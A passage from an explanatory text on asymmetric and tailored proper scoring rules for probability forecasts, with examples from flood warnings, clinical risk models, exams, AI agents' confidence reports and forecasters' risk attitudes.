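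| Report q | Beta rule, event occurs | Beta rule, no event | Weighted Brier, event occurs | Weighted Brier, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 0.05 | 2.43 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two rules agree at the extremes but create different incentives. Under the weighted Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.1 expects a penalty of 0.252 if she reports 0.1 and 0.225 if she reports 0.25, so she inflates her forecast. Under the beta rule, she expects 0.244 from the honest report and 0.330 from the inflated one. The difference comes mostly from the "no event" columns. The beta rule's penalty for a false alarm rises quickly at low reports, which removes the incentive to overstate a small risk.

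The excess expected penalty shows the preference. Suppose again that one flood forecaster believes the probability of a flood is 0.10 and reports 0.02, while another believes it is 0.90 and reports 0.98. The Brier score and log loss each penalize the two errors equally. On the scale of the table, the beta rule adds an expected penalty of 0.035 for the first error and 0.0001 for the second, a ratio of about 360.

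The ratio of 3 to 1 compares the maximum penalties for a miss and a false alarm. It doesn't mean that every miss counts three times as much as every false alarm. A report of 0 is a miss at every threshold if the event happens, and a report of 1 is a false alarm at every threshold if it doesn't. If the total weight W is finite and the weighted average threshold is m, the maximum penalty is (1 − m)W for a miss and mW for a false alarm. In the beta family with positive α and β, m is α/(α + β), so the ratio of these maximums is β/α. Here m is 0.25, the threshold of someone for whom a miss is as bad as three false alarms. But the rule also gives weight to people with a threshold of 0.05, for whom a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, and to people with thresholds above 0.5, who mind false alarms more than misses.

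The family includes the Brier score (α = β = 1, up to a constant factor) and log loss (α = β = 0). Buja and colleagues show that the penalty implicit in boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers, corresponds to α = β = −1/2 and puts even more weight on extreme thresholds than log loss does.

*Who has the best probabilities?* offers a score for earthquake forecasters that also belongs to the family, with α = 0 and β = 1. The penalty is q − 1 − ln q if an earthquake occurs and q if it doesn't. The weight is 1/t, which is almost the same as log loss's weight near zero, so the difference between forecasts of 0.001 and 0.0001 matters a great deal. The penalty is at most 1 for a false alarm but has no upper limit for a missed earthquake.

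### Repairing the outcome-weighted log loss

The clinic in the previous section multiplied the penalty by 9 whenever a patient turned out to have cancer, and its forecasters responded by overstating the risk. The clinic can keep that multiplier if it does the overstating itself. For a general outcome weight a, the forecaster reports q, and the clinic converts it to

r = aq/(aq + 1 − q)

before computing the weighted log loss:

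S(q, 1) = −a ln r

S(q, 0) = −ln(1 − r)

By the distortion formula, a forecaster who believes q wants the clinic to use exactly this r, so the rule is strictly proper. The clinic in effect treats r as an action and chooses the best one for her stated belief.

To find the threshold weight, write the penalty for a non-event in terms of q, as ln(1 + (a − 1)q) − ln(1 − q). Its slope is a/((1 − q)(1 + (a − 1)q)). Dividing the slope by q gives the weight, here written with t in place of q:

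w(t) = a/(t(1 − t)(1 + (a − 1)t))

This is the log-loss weight multiplied by a/(1 + (a − 1)t), where t is the threshold. The multiplier falls from a at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1. With a = 9, it is 5 at a threshold of 0.1, 1.8 at 0.5 and 1.1 at 0.9.

Suppose the forecaster reports 0.1 for the patient with a 10% chance of cancer. Under the repair, the clinic converts that to 0.5, and her expected penalty is 1.25. If she reports 0.5, as she would have before the repair, the clinic converts it to 0.9, and her expected penalty rises to 2.17.

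The repaired score stays close to log loss at high probabilities. Reporting 0.98 when one believes 0.90 adds 0.087 to the expected penalty, compared with 0.084 under log loss. Reporting 0.02 when one believes 0.10 adds 0.58, compared with the same 0.084. The repaired score suits a clinic that wants extra care with small risks but still wants care with large ones, while the beta rule with weight (1 − t)² suits a clinic that cares little whether a forecaster says 0.90 or 0.98. The repaired score also keeps log loss's infinite penalties for wrong reports of 0 and 1.

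### Choosing where the weight goes

If a user knows her costs exactly and faces a single decision, those costs determine the scoring rule, which is a step at her decision threshold. But a step works poorly for fitting models, and Buja and colleagues note that users rarely know their costs precisely. They recommend a weight that peaks in the range of interest, so that small changes in the assumed costs don't change the conclusions much.

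In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers suggest two steps for setting the parameters of the beta family. The first is to set the mean threshold, α/(α + β), from the relative cost of misses and false alarms. The second is to choose the sum α + β, which roughly expresses how certain one is about that cost ratio. A larger sum concentrates the weight around the mean. They stress that the costs should be those of the person using the forecasts, who may see them differently from the forecasters.

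The sum is harder to interpret than the mean, but one can choose it by checking how much weight falls in the plausible range. Suppose clinicians accept thresholds from 5% to 20% for a biopsy and consider 10% typical:

| α | β | Share of weight between 5% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (Brier score) | 15% |
| 1 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 18 | 67% |
| 4 | 36 | 84% |

The last three rows all have a mean of 10%, but with α = 1 and β = 9, the weight is highest at zero and declines from there. A peak inside the plausible range requires α above 1.

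Concentrating the weight too narrowly brings back the weakness of the single step. Merkle and Steyvers note that with α = 30 and β = 90, a forecaster who always says 0.85 and one who always says 0.5 get practically equal scores. The rule is strictly proper, but they call it "practically non-strict". If other people will use the forecast for decisions at other thresholds, the rule must keep some weight at those thresholds.

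A simpler choice is to give equal weight to all thresholds within a range and none to those outside it. Equal weight per percentage point gives the part of the Brier score that comes from that range, and equal weight per unit of log-odds gives the corresponding part of log loss. This is easy to explain to a panel of doctors, but the score depends on exactly where the limits are set, since an upper limit of 20% gives full weight to a threshold of 19% and none to one of 21%.

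The choice of scoring rule affects fitted models as well as comparisons of finished forecasts, at least when the model is too simple to get every probability right. Buja and colleagues show this with artificial data designed by Hand and Vinciotti. Each of 4,000 points has two measurements, and the probability of the event rises like a spiral ramp around one corner of a square. The boundaries where the probability passes 0.3 and 0.5 are straight lines, but they aren't parallel. Logistic regression can produce only parallel boundaries, and with log loss its 0.3 boundary was nearly parallel to the true 0.5 boundary. With a beta weight concentrated around 0.3, the same kind of model produced roughly the right 0.3 boundary.

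They also used real data on diabetes among Pima Indians, with 724 usable records. They fitted ordinary logistic regression on 200 random splits of the data and a tailored version on another 200, then compared the decision losses on the held-out records. The tailored version used a beta weight averaging 0.9, which suits a user who minds false alarms more than misses. It had clearly lower losses at a threshold of 0.95, a borderline advantage at 0.90, and slightly higher losses at 0.50. This is modest evidence from one dataset, but it fits the theory's prediction that the model loses a little accuracy where the rule has little weight and gains some where it has more.

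Tailoring can make fitting harder, however. Log loss combined with the usual logistic curve is convex, so a program that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a false minimum. With that curve, a rule in the beta family is convex only if α and β are both between −1 and 0. The Brier score and the tailored rules in the table above all fall outside that range. Buja and colleagues argue that the resulting estimates can still be reasonably stable unless the model overfits, and suggest shrinking the model's coefficients as a safeguard.

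### Weights in clinical prediction

Medical researchers have several methods for judging how useful a risk model is for making decisions. The methods differ mainly in how much the user has to specify.

A *decision curve*, developed by Andrew Vickers and colleagues, plots a model's net benefit at every threshold. Net benefit, which the ovarian cancer study also used, is the share of patients who have the disease minus L/(1 − t), where L is the model's average decision loss at threshold t. At any one threshold, it therefore ranks models exactly as the step-shaped proper rule does. If one model's curve is higher throughout the plausible range, that model is better under every weighting of that range, so nobody has to choose weights.

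When two models' decision curves cross, an overall comparison requires someone to choose how to weight the thresholds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of decision curves have avoided measuring the area under them, which leaves the method without an overall verdict in such cases. There is good reason to be wary of the area under the whole curve. Net benefit divides the loss by 1 − t, so averaging it evenly over all thresholds weights the loss by w(t) = 1/(1 − t). This puts most of the weight on high thresholds, where false alarms are worse than misses. Between 5% and 20%, the weight varies only from 1.05 to 1.25, so averaging net benefit over that range is nearly the same as weighting the loss equally.

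David Hand's *H-measure* and the *weighted Brier score* of Zhu and others both average decision losses over a beta distribution of costs. The weighted Brier score is calculated from the stated probabilities themselves, so it is a proper rule of the kind described above. The H-measure uses the best cutoff for each model at each cost, so it doesn't penalize a model that ranks patients correctly but gives probabilities that are all too high. A clinic that acts on the stated probabilities needs to know about that fault.

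Flores and colleagues object that most doctors, and perhaps most machine-learning practitioners, have no intuition for the spread of a beta distribution. They say that Zhu and others give no procedure for setting this spread and that Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend one default value for everybody. Flores and colleagues propose instead that the clinic fix its cost ratio and state the lowest and highest share of sick patients it might see when using the model.

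That share matters because a model's forecasts depend on how common the disease was where researchers developed the model. Suppose 10% of patients had the disease there, and a clinic's threshold is a risk of 0.1. If sick patients look the same everywhere, and healthy patients do too, a true risk of 0.1 corresponds to an original forecast of 0.19 in a clinic where 5% have the disease, and to 0.047 in one where 20% do. A clinic that knows only that its share is between 5% and 20% therefore knows only that its threshold for the original forecast is between 0.047 and 0.19.

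Flores and colleagues average the net benefit over this range, treating the log-odds of the disease's frequency as uniformly distributed. The result is the repaired log score with limits on the converted forecast. Its outcome weight is the cost ratio times the number of healthy patients per sick patient in the original data, here 9 × 9 = 81. The scorer converts the forecast with that weight, raises any converted value below 0.80 to 0.80, lowers any above 0.95 to 0.95, and computes the weighted log loss. The rule is proper, but the limits keep it from being strictly proper.

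| Method | What the user specifies | Treatment of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Decision curve | A plausible range, for reading the plot | Shown separately, with no overall score |
| H-measure | A typical cost ratio and a spread | Beta weight, with the best cutoff chosen for each cost |
| Weighted Brier score | A typical cost ratio and a spread | Beta weight on the stated probabilities |
| Bounded log score | One cost ratio and a range of disease frequencies | Repaired log weight inside the range, none outside |

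The bounded score is useful to a clinic that is sure of its costs but unsure what mix of patients it will see. It is less useful when doctors disagree about the costs. Flores and colleagues describe a version that also averages over costs, but they say its formulas are opaque and slow to compute.

One illustration of the approach uses predictions of death among intensive-care patients from the public part of the eICU database. The predictions came from APACHE IV, an established severity score. The area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how a model ranks patients, was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. Averaging accuracy over a range of death rates gave a less favourable result for African American patients, and at equal death rates accuracy was consistently lower for them. The predictions separated patients who died from those who survived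 more sharply among African American patients, but they were badly miscalibrated for this group and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients.

We can't conclude much about American hospitals from this example. Flores and colleagues say the sample is too small to generalize from, because about 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of patients died. The example also averages accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally, so it shows how to use a range but not how to use unequal costs.

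### Tests that allow "I don't know"

Net benefit also describes a way of marking tests. Suppose an exam gives one point for a right answer, nothing for a blank, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A student who thinks her answer has probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points if she gives it. That is positive only if p is greater than t, so she should answer when her confidence exceeds t and otherwise leave a blank. Her average mark per question is the net benefit at threshold t, with answering in place of flagging a patient.

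| Confidence needed to answer | Deduction for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

With no deduction, t is 0, and a student should guess whenever she has any chance of being right. An examiner who considers a confident mistake much worse than a blank can express this by announcing a high t before the exam.

The marks show only whether the student's confidence is above or below t, as with any rule that has a single threshold. The examiner would learn more by asking for a probability along with each answer, but the student would then be choosing the answer whose correctness she forecasts. If the examiner grades only the probability, using the Brier score, the student can give an answer she knows is wrong, assign it a probability of 0, and get a perfect score. Giving marks for right answers removes that incentive. Under the t/(1 − t) rule, she does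 best by considering the answer she thinks is most likely to be right and then deciding whether to give it.

### Asymmetric rules that measure skill

A scoring rule can have unequal penalties without expressing unequal costs. In *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994), Robert Winkler introduced a family of asymmetric rules to measure how much skill a forecast contains and to make scores comparable between situations. Brier scores for rain, for instance, are lower in a desert than in a wet city even if both forecasters only quote the local frequency.

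His solution compares each forecast with a baseline b, usually the long-run frequency of the event. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will succeed, gives the formula for the quadratic version. With the sign reversed to make it a penalty, it is

[(1 − q)² − (1 − b)²]/D if the event occurs

[q² − b²]/D if it does not

where D is b² for reports up to b and (1 − b)² for reports above it. Quoting the baseline always gives 0, and a perfect forecast gives −1.

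The divisor D depends on the report, which would normally make a rule improper. This rule stays proper because both numerators are zero at q = b, so the penalties don't jump where the divisor changes. The threshold weight is also positive on both sides of the baseline, at 2/b² below it and 2/(1 − b)² above it. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) cites Winkler's result that, for a fixed baseline, the adjusted rule is strictly proper whenever the original rule is. An ordinary skill score lacks this property because its divisor depends on the outcome.

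For an event with a frequency of 0.1, Winkler's rule gives a penalty of 19 for a miss (reporting 0 when the event occurs) and 1.22 for a false alarm (reporting 1 when it doesn't). This asymmetry comes entirely from the event's frequency. The rule is symmetric for an event that happens half the time, and it penalizes false alarms more heavily for one that happens nine times in ten. For a flood agency, however, the relative costs of misses and false alarms don't reverse just because it starts forecasting for a valley where floods are more frequent.

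Winkler's rule seems to work as intended. When he applied it to rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service, its scores depended less on the local climate than the Brier score or the ordinary skill score did. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) reports that the correlation with the average frequency of rain was 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.76 for the ordinary skill score and 0.44 for Winkler's rule. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses a logarithmic version of the rule, with the baseline set to the event's frequency in the training data.

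*On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) extends the idea with a rule that has a single step at the event's base rate. If the base rate is b, the penalty is 1 − b for a miss and b for a false alarm. An agency that always predicts a flood and one that never does both have an expected penalty of b(1 − b). The two uninformed strategies therefore score equally, which is the purpose of an equitable score. If floods happen on 5% of days, the rule is, by coincidence, identical to that of an agency that considers one miss as bad as nineteen false alarms.

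Someone who wants scores to be comparable and also to reflect which errors matter more has to choose which of these aims the asymmetry will serve. A practical compromise is to choose w based on the costs and report the baseline forecast's score under the same rule alongside the forecaster's.

### An asymmetric score for AI agents

Researchers have recently used the beta family to evaluate AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) ask an agent to state, after each step, the probability that it will eventually complete its task. Their *Trajectory Proper Score* grades each report against the final result and adds up the grades, usually giving early steps more weight. If the step weights are fixed in advance, they work like question weights, and the agent's best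 strategy is to report its true chance of success at every step.

In their experiments, however, the weights depend on how many steps each task took. With the default schedule, the first report has a weight of 0.4 in a task that ends after four steps and 0.2 in one that ends after nine. If successful tasks tended to be short and failures long, the weights would in effect depend on the outcome. For example, if every success took four steps and every failure took nine, an agent that believed it had an even chance of success would get its best expected score by reporting 0.67 at the first step. How much this matters in practice depends on how closely length and success are related.

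Besides log loss and the Brier score, Raghu and colleagues use the beta rule with α = 2 and β = 4. The event here is success, so a miss means giving up on a task that would have succeeded, and a false alarm means continuing with one that will fail. In their appendix, they recommend choosing α smaller than β to give more weight to overconfidence, where an agent reports a high chance of success and then fails. Such overconfidence could delay a handover to a human.

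Their own formulas give the opposite emphasis for the most serious errors. The weight is t(1 − t)³, so the largest penalties are

∫ t(1 − t)⁴ dt from 0 to 1 = 1/30

for reporting 0 on a task that succeeds, and

∫ t²(1 − t)³ dt from 0 to 1 = 1/60

for reporting 1 on a task that fails. The mean threshold is 1/3, which belongs to somebody who minds abandoning a good task twice as much as continuing with a doomed one. If an agent believes that it has an even chance, claiming certain failure adds nine times as much to its expected penalty as claiming certain success.

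The appendix's description fits some milder errors. Reporting 0.5 when the true chance is 0.1 adds 0.0070 to the expected penalty, while reporting 0.5 when it is 0.9 adds only 0.0027. The rule therefore discourages presenting a nearly hopeless task as an even bet, but it does little to discourage presenting an even bet as a near-certainty. Raghu and colleagues observe that agents' stated confidence often clusters near 0.95 or 1. On a failed task, a report of 0.8 already receives 98% of the maximum penalty, so reports of 0.8, 0.95 and 1 get almost the same score.

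Swapping the values to α = 4 and β = 2 would give the emphasis the appendix describes. The maximum penalties would also swap, and claiming certain success on an even bet would add nine times as much expected penalty as claiming certain failure. A report of 0.8 on a failed task would receive about two-thirds of the maximum penalty, so the agent would still have a reason not to report a higher probability.

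## Penalties that no proper scoring rule can have

A designer can use a threshold weight to choose which decisions a scoring rule emphasizes, but she has less freedom over the penalties themselves. For a yes-or-no event, no proper rule lets her choose the penalty curves for misses and false alarms independently, and none rewards forecasters for leaning towards caution.

### One curve fixes the other

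Every scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has two penalty curves, S(q, 1) for when the event occurs and S(q, 0) for when it doesn't. By the slope condition behind the threshold formula, a smooth rule is proper only if the ratio of the first curve's steepness to the second's is (1 − q)/q at every report q. At a report of 0.1, for example, raising the report must lower the penalty for an event nine times as fast as it raises the penalty for a non-event. A forecaster who believes 0.1 thinks the non-event is nine times as likely, so with any other ratio she could lower her expected penalty by moving her report slightly up or down.

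Suppose the flood agency wants to penalize forecasters by (1 − q)⁴ when there is a flood. The slope of that curve is −4(1 − q)³. Multiplying its size by q/(1 − q) gives the slope of the other curve, 4q(1 − q)², so the penalty on dry days has to be

S(q, 0) = 2q² − 8q³/3 + q⁴,

plus a constant if the agency likes. This is four times the beta rule with α = 1 and β = 3. The agency can't choose q⁴ for dry days, although that looks like the natural partner:

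| Report q | Flood: (1 − q)⁴ | Dry: the penalty propriety requires | Dry: q⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.656 | 0.017 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.316 | 0.087 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.229 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |

The agency might object that the penalty for a report of 1 on a dry day should be 1, not 1/3. It could add 2/3 to the penalty on every dry day, but adding a fixed amount doesn't make any error worse relative to another.

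The tie between the flood and dry curves also means that a proper rule can't be lenient on only one kind of day. If the agency decides that any report above 0.5 is good enough on a flood day, the flood curve is flat above 0.5. The dry curve must then be flat there too, so a forecaster who says 0.99 on a dry day gets the same penalty as one who says 0.51.

A proper scoring rule can give an infinite penalty only to a report of exactly 0 or 1. This follows from the slope condition, which *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) restates with the requirement that the total weight between any two thresholds above 0 and below 1 is finite. If a report of 0.3 carried an infinite penalty, a forecaster who believed 0.3 would report something else.

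### Powers of the error

An obvious way to make large errors matter more is to raise the error to a higher power. Let the penalty be |y − q|ᵏ, so that k = 1 gives the absolute error and k = 2 the Brier score. The two curves then have slopes of size k(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ and kqᵏ⁻¹. These stand in the ratio 1 − q to q at every report only if k = 2. (Buja and colleagues use the same condition to check the Brier score and log loss.)

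For other powers above 1, setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero gives the report that a forecaster with belief p should make:

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(k − 1)).

In other words, the power divides her log odds by k − 1. The results are far from honest:

| Power k | Belief 0.01 | Belief 0.10 | Belief 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
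| 3 | 0.091 | 0.25 | 0.396 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 0.325 | 0.430 |

With a power k above 2, the forecaster mainly wants to avoid a very large error, so she moves her forecast towards 0.5, where neither outcome can produce one. With a power below 2, she moves it towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and when k is 1 or less she reports exactly 0 or 1. If an agency uses the fourth power because it can't tolerate large errors, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% will report 32%.

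The agency can still get something close to what it wanted by penalizing a forecaster by the loss from the best action given her report. It treats the fourth power of the error as the loss from choosing a number, and chooses the number that minimizes the expected loss under her report. If she reports 0.1, the agency converts this to 0.325, and the penalty is the fourth power of the difference between 0.325 and the outcome. This rule is proper, so it has a threshold weight. Relative to its value at 0.5, that weight is 3.3 at a threshold of 0.1, 33 at 0.01 and about 250 at 0.001. The figures for log loss are 2.8, 25 and 250. The proper version of the fourth-power penalty therefore weights thresholds over this range much as log loss does, though its penalty never exceeds 1.

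### Bending a proper score

The fourth power of the error is the Brier score squared, and the absolute error is its square root. Applying a nonlinear function like these to a proper score generally makes it improper. Squaring log loss has a similar effect to squaring the Brier score, since a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.1 then does best by reporting about 0.29.

Multiplying a score by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves it proper, but a nonlinear transformation changes penalties unevenly. Squaring, for example, increases large penalties relative to small ones, and the larger penalty usually belongs to the outcome that the forecaster thinks is unlikely. The effect is like giving that outcome more weight, except that the weight depends on the reported probability.

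Squaring the penalties can make even a rule with a single step improper. Alice's umbrella rule penalizes a forecaster by 3 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm, with the step at 0.4. If the penalties are squared to 9 and 4 but the step stays at 0.4, a forecaster prefers to report above the step whenever she believes the chance of rain is above 4/13, or about 0.31. If she believes 0.35, she will report more than 0.4. The zero-one score stays proper under squaring, or any other increasing curve, because it takes only two values and a straight line can match any curve at two points.

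Applying the curve to an average score has a different effect from applying it to each forecast's score. Suppose a weather service publishes the square root of each forecaster's average Brier score for the year. The root doesn't change the forecasters' ranking. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected root has a reason to misreport, but it is very slight if she makes thousands of independent forecasts, because her average will vary little and the curve is almost straight over a short range.

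### Caution belongs in the decision

The head of the flood agency may want her forecasters to err on the safe side, so that someone who believes the chance of a flood is 0.03 says 0.06. No proper scoring rule can give them a reason to do this, because a proper rule never gives any report a better expected score than the honest one.

An asymmetric proper rule can penalize reporting too low more than reporting too high by the same amount, but it gives a forecaster no reason to add a safety margin. On the scale used for it earlier, the beta rule adds 0.035 to the expected penalty of a forecaster who believes 0.10 and reports 0.02, and 0.028 if she reports 0.18. She can avoid both by reporting 0.10. The asymmetry can still affect how she spends her time, or which errors remain in a model too simple to get everything right.

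The same is true when she is unsure of the probability itself. If she trusts two models of the river equally, and one gives a 0.02 chance of a flood and the other gives 0.10, her overall probability of a flood is 0.06. Under any proper rule, including a very asymmetric one, she does best by reporting 0.06, because the expected penalty for any report depends only on her overall probability and not on how much the models disagree.

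The agency can better express its caution by lowering its threshold for evacuating. If 0.05 isn't careful enough, it can use 0.03, which treats one miss as being as bad as about 32 false alarms. This leaves the forecast usable by an insurer or a farmer with different costs. If the forecaster adds a safety margin to the probability and the agency also lowers its threshold, they count the same preference twice, like the clinic with the outcome-weighted score.

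### What people dislike about a wrong prediction

Scoring rules that penalize large errors especially heavily may not match how most people feel about errors. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, ran 16 studies and found evidence of what he calls diminishing sensitivity to error. Going from a perfect prediction to one that is off by one bothers people more than going from off by one to off by two, and later steps bother them even less. Under the Brier score, as with other squared errors, each further step instead adds a larger penalty than the one before.

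In four of the studies, about 250 online participants each saw a record of past outcomes and predicted the next one. Nobody paid them for accuracy, since a payment formula might have determined the answer. The records were lopsided or had two peaks, so that the mean, the median and the most common value differed:

| Next outcome to predict | Mean | Median | Most common | Predicted within 0.5 of the most common |
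|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted petals on a flower, 0 to 5 | 3.2 | 4 | 5 | 68% |
| Departure time of a flight | 6:18 | 6:13 | 6:10 | 41% |
| Lunches a colleague buys per week | 2.43 | 2 | 0 and 5 | 61% |
| Star rating of a USB charger | 3.91 | 4 | 5 | 63% |

Someone minimizing squared error would predict the mean, and someone minimizing absolute error would predict the median. Confusion about numbers doesn't seem to explain the results. Among people who got three numeracy questions right, 68% predicted near the charger's most common rating, compared with two of the seven who got none right.

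In two further studies, people rated on a nine-point scale how happy they or somebody else would be with predictions of varying accuracy. For the flower, being off by one instead of exactly right lowered the average rating by 2.30 points, and no further step of error lowered it by more than 0.95. For a bet on a die, the first step lowered it by 5.25 points and no further step by more than 0.20. The results may differ because a bet on a die usually wins or loses outright.

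The most persuasive studies had people choose between two prediction models, with a bonus that depended on the model they chose. In one study, the first model was exactly right eight times out of nine and off by nine once. The second, which minimized squared error, was off by one eight times and off by eight once. The expected bonus was the same for both, and 87% of participants chose the first. In another study, the bonus rewarded low squared error, so choosing the model with more exact predictions reduced an expected bonus of just over a dollar by about six cents, and 87% still chose it.

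People also care how far off a model is, though. When choosing between two models, 92% of people preferred the one that was always off by one to the one that was exactly right twice in ten trials but otherwise off by four or eight.

Diminishing sensitivity corresponds to a power k below 1. If we penalized probability forecasts this way, a forecaster who believes 0.3 would minimize their expected penalty by reporting 0. But the studies are about *point predictions*, in which a person names a single value for a quantity and the error is the distance from that value to the outcome. They don't show how people want probability forecasts graded.

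The preference can still guide the choice of a point prediction from an honest distribution. A forecaster first reports how likely each number of spotted petals is, under a proper rule. The user then chooses the number with the lowest expected penalty, using their own penalty. The best prediction is 3.2 under squared error and 4 under absolute error. Dietvorst calculates that it stays at 4 for powers below 1 until the power drops to about 0.22, when it jumps to 5. Any power can be used at this stage, because the forecaster has already reported the whole distribution.

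The reverse, inferring someone's beliefs from a single number, is much harder. Dietvorst cites a 1978 study in which students predicted that they would live ten years longer than average. The study attributed this to a self-serving bias. But in the United States in 2015, the mean age at death was 78.9 and the most common was 87, so the students might have been naming the most common age at death, without any bias.

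The 16 studies agree well despite their different designs, but Dietvorst deliberately chose situations in which different penalties lead to different predictions, which isn't the case in many real situations. He also notes that people who make many predictions at once, or set a policy, might care more about large errors. The results are good evidence about how people react to a single low-stakes prediction, but weaker evidence about what a flood agency wants over a year of forecasts.

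### Forecasters who dislike risk

A forecaster's own preferences can distort her reports even under a proper rule. Suppose the agency pays her $100 minus $100 times her Brier penalty. She will report honestly if she maximizes her expected payment. If she is risk-averse, an extra dollar means less to her when the payment is already large, so she maximizes the expected value of a curved function of the payment. Her risk aversion then bends the proper score, as a curve built into the rule would.

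If her utility is the square root of the payment, for example, she reports 0.17 when she believes 0.10. A risk-seeking forecaster with the same belief, whose utility is the square of the payment, reports 0. Winkler and Murphy showed in 1970 that, under the Brier score, risk-averse forecasters move towards 0.5 and risk-seeking ones move towards certainty. Risk aversion therefore doesn't give the flood agency the caution it wants, because the forecaster who says 0.17 instead of 0.10 will also say 0.83 instead of 0.90.

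Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, describes a correction that Winkler proposed in 1969, which is to pay the forecaster the amount of money whose utility to her equals the proper score. With the square-root utility and a top payment of $1, the agency would pay her the square of 1 minus the Brier penalty. Her utility is then 1 minus the penalty, so she again does best by reporting honestly. But the agency has to know her utility function.

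Even adjusting the rule to a forecaster's utility may not be enough, because many psychologists and economists think people also distort probabilities when they make choices, typically giving small ones too much weight. Carvalho proves that under such a rule, a forecaster who does this reports the distorted weights instead of her beliefs. Using distortion curves that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, he calculates that if she believes an event has a probability of 0.2, she reports 0.393 when all the payments are gains and 0.257 when they are all losses. With another theory of choice he gets 0.431, so the right correction depends on which theory describes her.

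In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) correct the reports afterwards instead of changing the payments. They first measure how each person's reports relate to known probabilities. If someone reports 0.17 for an event known to have a probability of 0.10, her report of 0.17 on another question probably also means 0.10. They tested this in an experiment with statements such as the claim that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. They conclude that the method is feasible, but it takes a lot of work because each person needs her own correction curve.

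The distortion depends on which outcome pays more, and under the Brier score this switches as the report crosses 0.5. With Carvalho's curve for gains, everyone whose belief is between about 0.36 and 0.64 reports exactly 0.5, and no correction can recover their individual beliefs. To measure the curves, Carvalho adds a fixed amount to the score for one outcome, which keeps the rule proper but makes that outcome always pay more.

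Smaller payments also reduce misreporting by risk-averse forecasters. Leonard Savage thought the assumption of risk neutrality was tolerable for moderate sums, and Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, prove a version of this for forecasters whose aversion to a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. If that aversion has a known limit, scaling down any proper rule far enough keeps every report within any chosen margin of the forecaster's belief. For example, if a forecaster's utility from x dollars is −e^(−x/100) and she gives an event a probability of 0.10, she reports 0.175 when each point of Brier penalty costs her $100, and 0.107 when it costs $10. But at $10 a point, carelessly reporting 0.3 costs her on average only 40 cents more than reporting 0.10, so she has less reason to think hard about her forecast.

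The agency can avoid this trade-off by paying the expert in chances of a prize. Sandroni and Shmaya describe a scheme with two possible rewards, in which a better score gives the expert a better chance of the larger one. With the Brier score, the agency could pay her $100 with probability 1 − (q − y)² and nothing otherwise. Her overall chance of winning is then 1 minus her expected Brier penalty. If she prefers $100 to nothing, she wants that chance to be as high as possible, whatever her attitude to risk, so she reports honestly. This assumes that she combines the uncertainty about the flood and the uncertainty of the draw into a single chance of winning.

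This requires her to have a single probability for the flood. Chambers and colleagues point out that such schemes don't solve the problem of forecasters who have no definite probability, or who dislike not knowing one. Grünwald and Dawid had already analysed a forecaster who considers a range of probabilities and guards against the worst expected score within it. Under the Brier score, she reports the probability in her range that is closest to 0.5. If her range for a flood is 0.02 to 0.10, she says 0.10, which the agency might welcome, but she says 0.90 if her range is 0.90 to 0.98.

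## More than two outcomes, when some confusions are worse than others

When a forecast covers three or more outcomes, it can matter which wrong outcome received the probability. Suppose a pathologist gives probabilities for three diagnoses in order of gravity: a growth is benign, a low-grade cancer or a high-grade cancer. It turns out to be benign. All three of these forecasts gave the truth a probability of 0.5:

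| Benign, low-grade, high-grade | Log loss | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Most doctors would prefer the first forecast to the last, which could send a healthy patient to major surgery, but log loss and the Brier score penalize the two equally.

The *ranked probability score* separates them by adding up the two-outcome Brier penalties for a yes-or-no question at each cut in the scale. Here the questions are whether it is cancer at all and whether it is high-grade. The first forecast gave "yes" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and both answers were no, so the penalty is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. This is the continuous ranked probability score with categories in place of wind speeds. It is strictly proper because the honest probability minimizes the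 expected penalty on each question, and the probabilities for the two questions determine those of all three categories. The excess expected penalty is the sum of the squared errors at the cuts, which matches the formula that *Proper Scoring Rules* gives for the continuous version.

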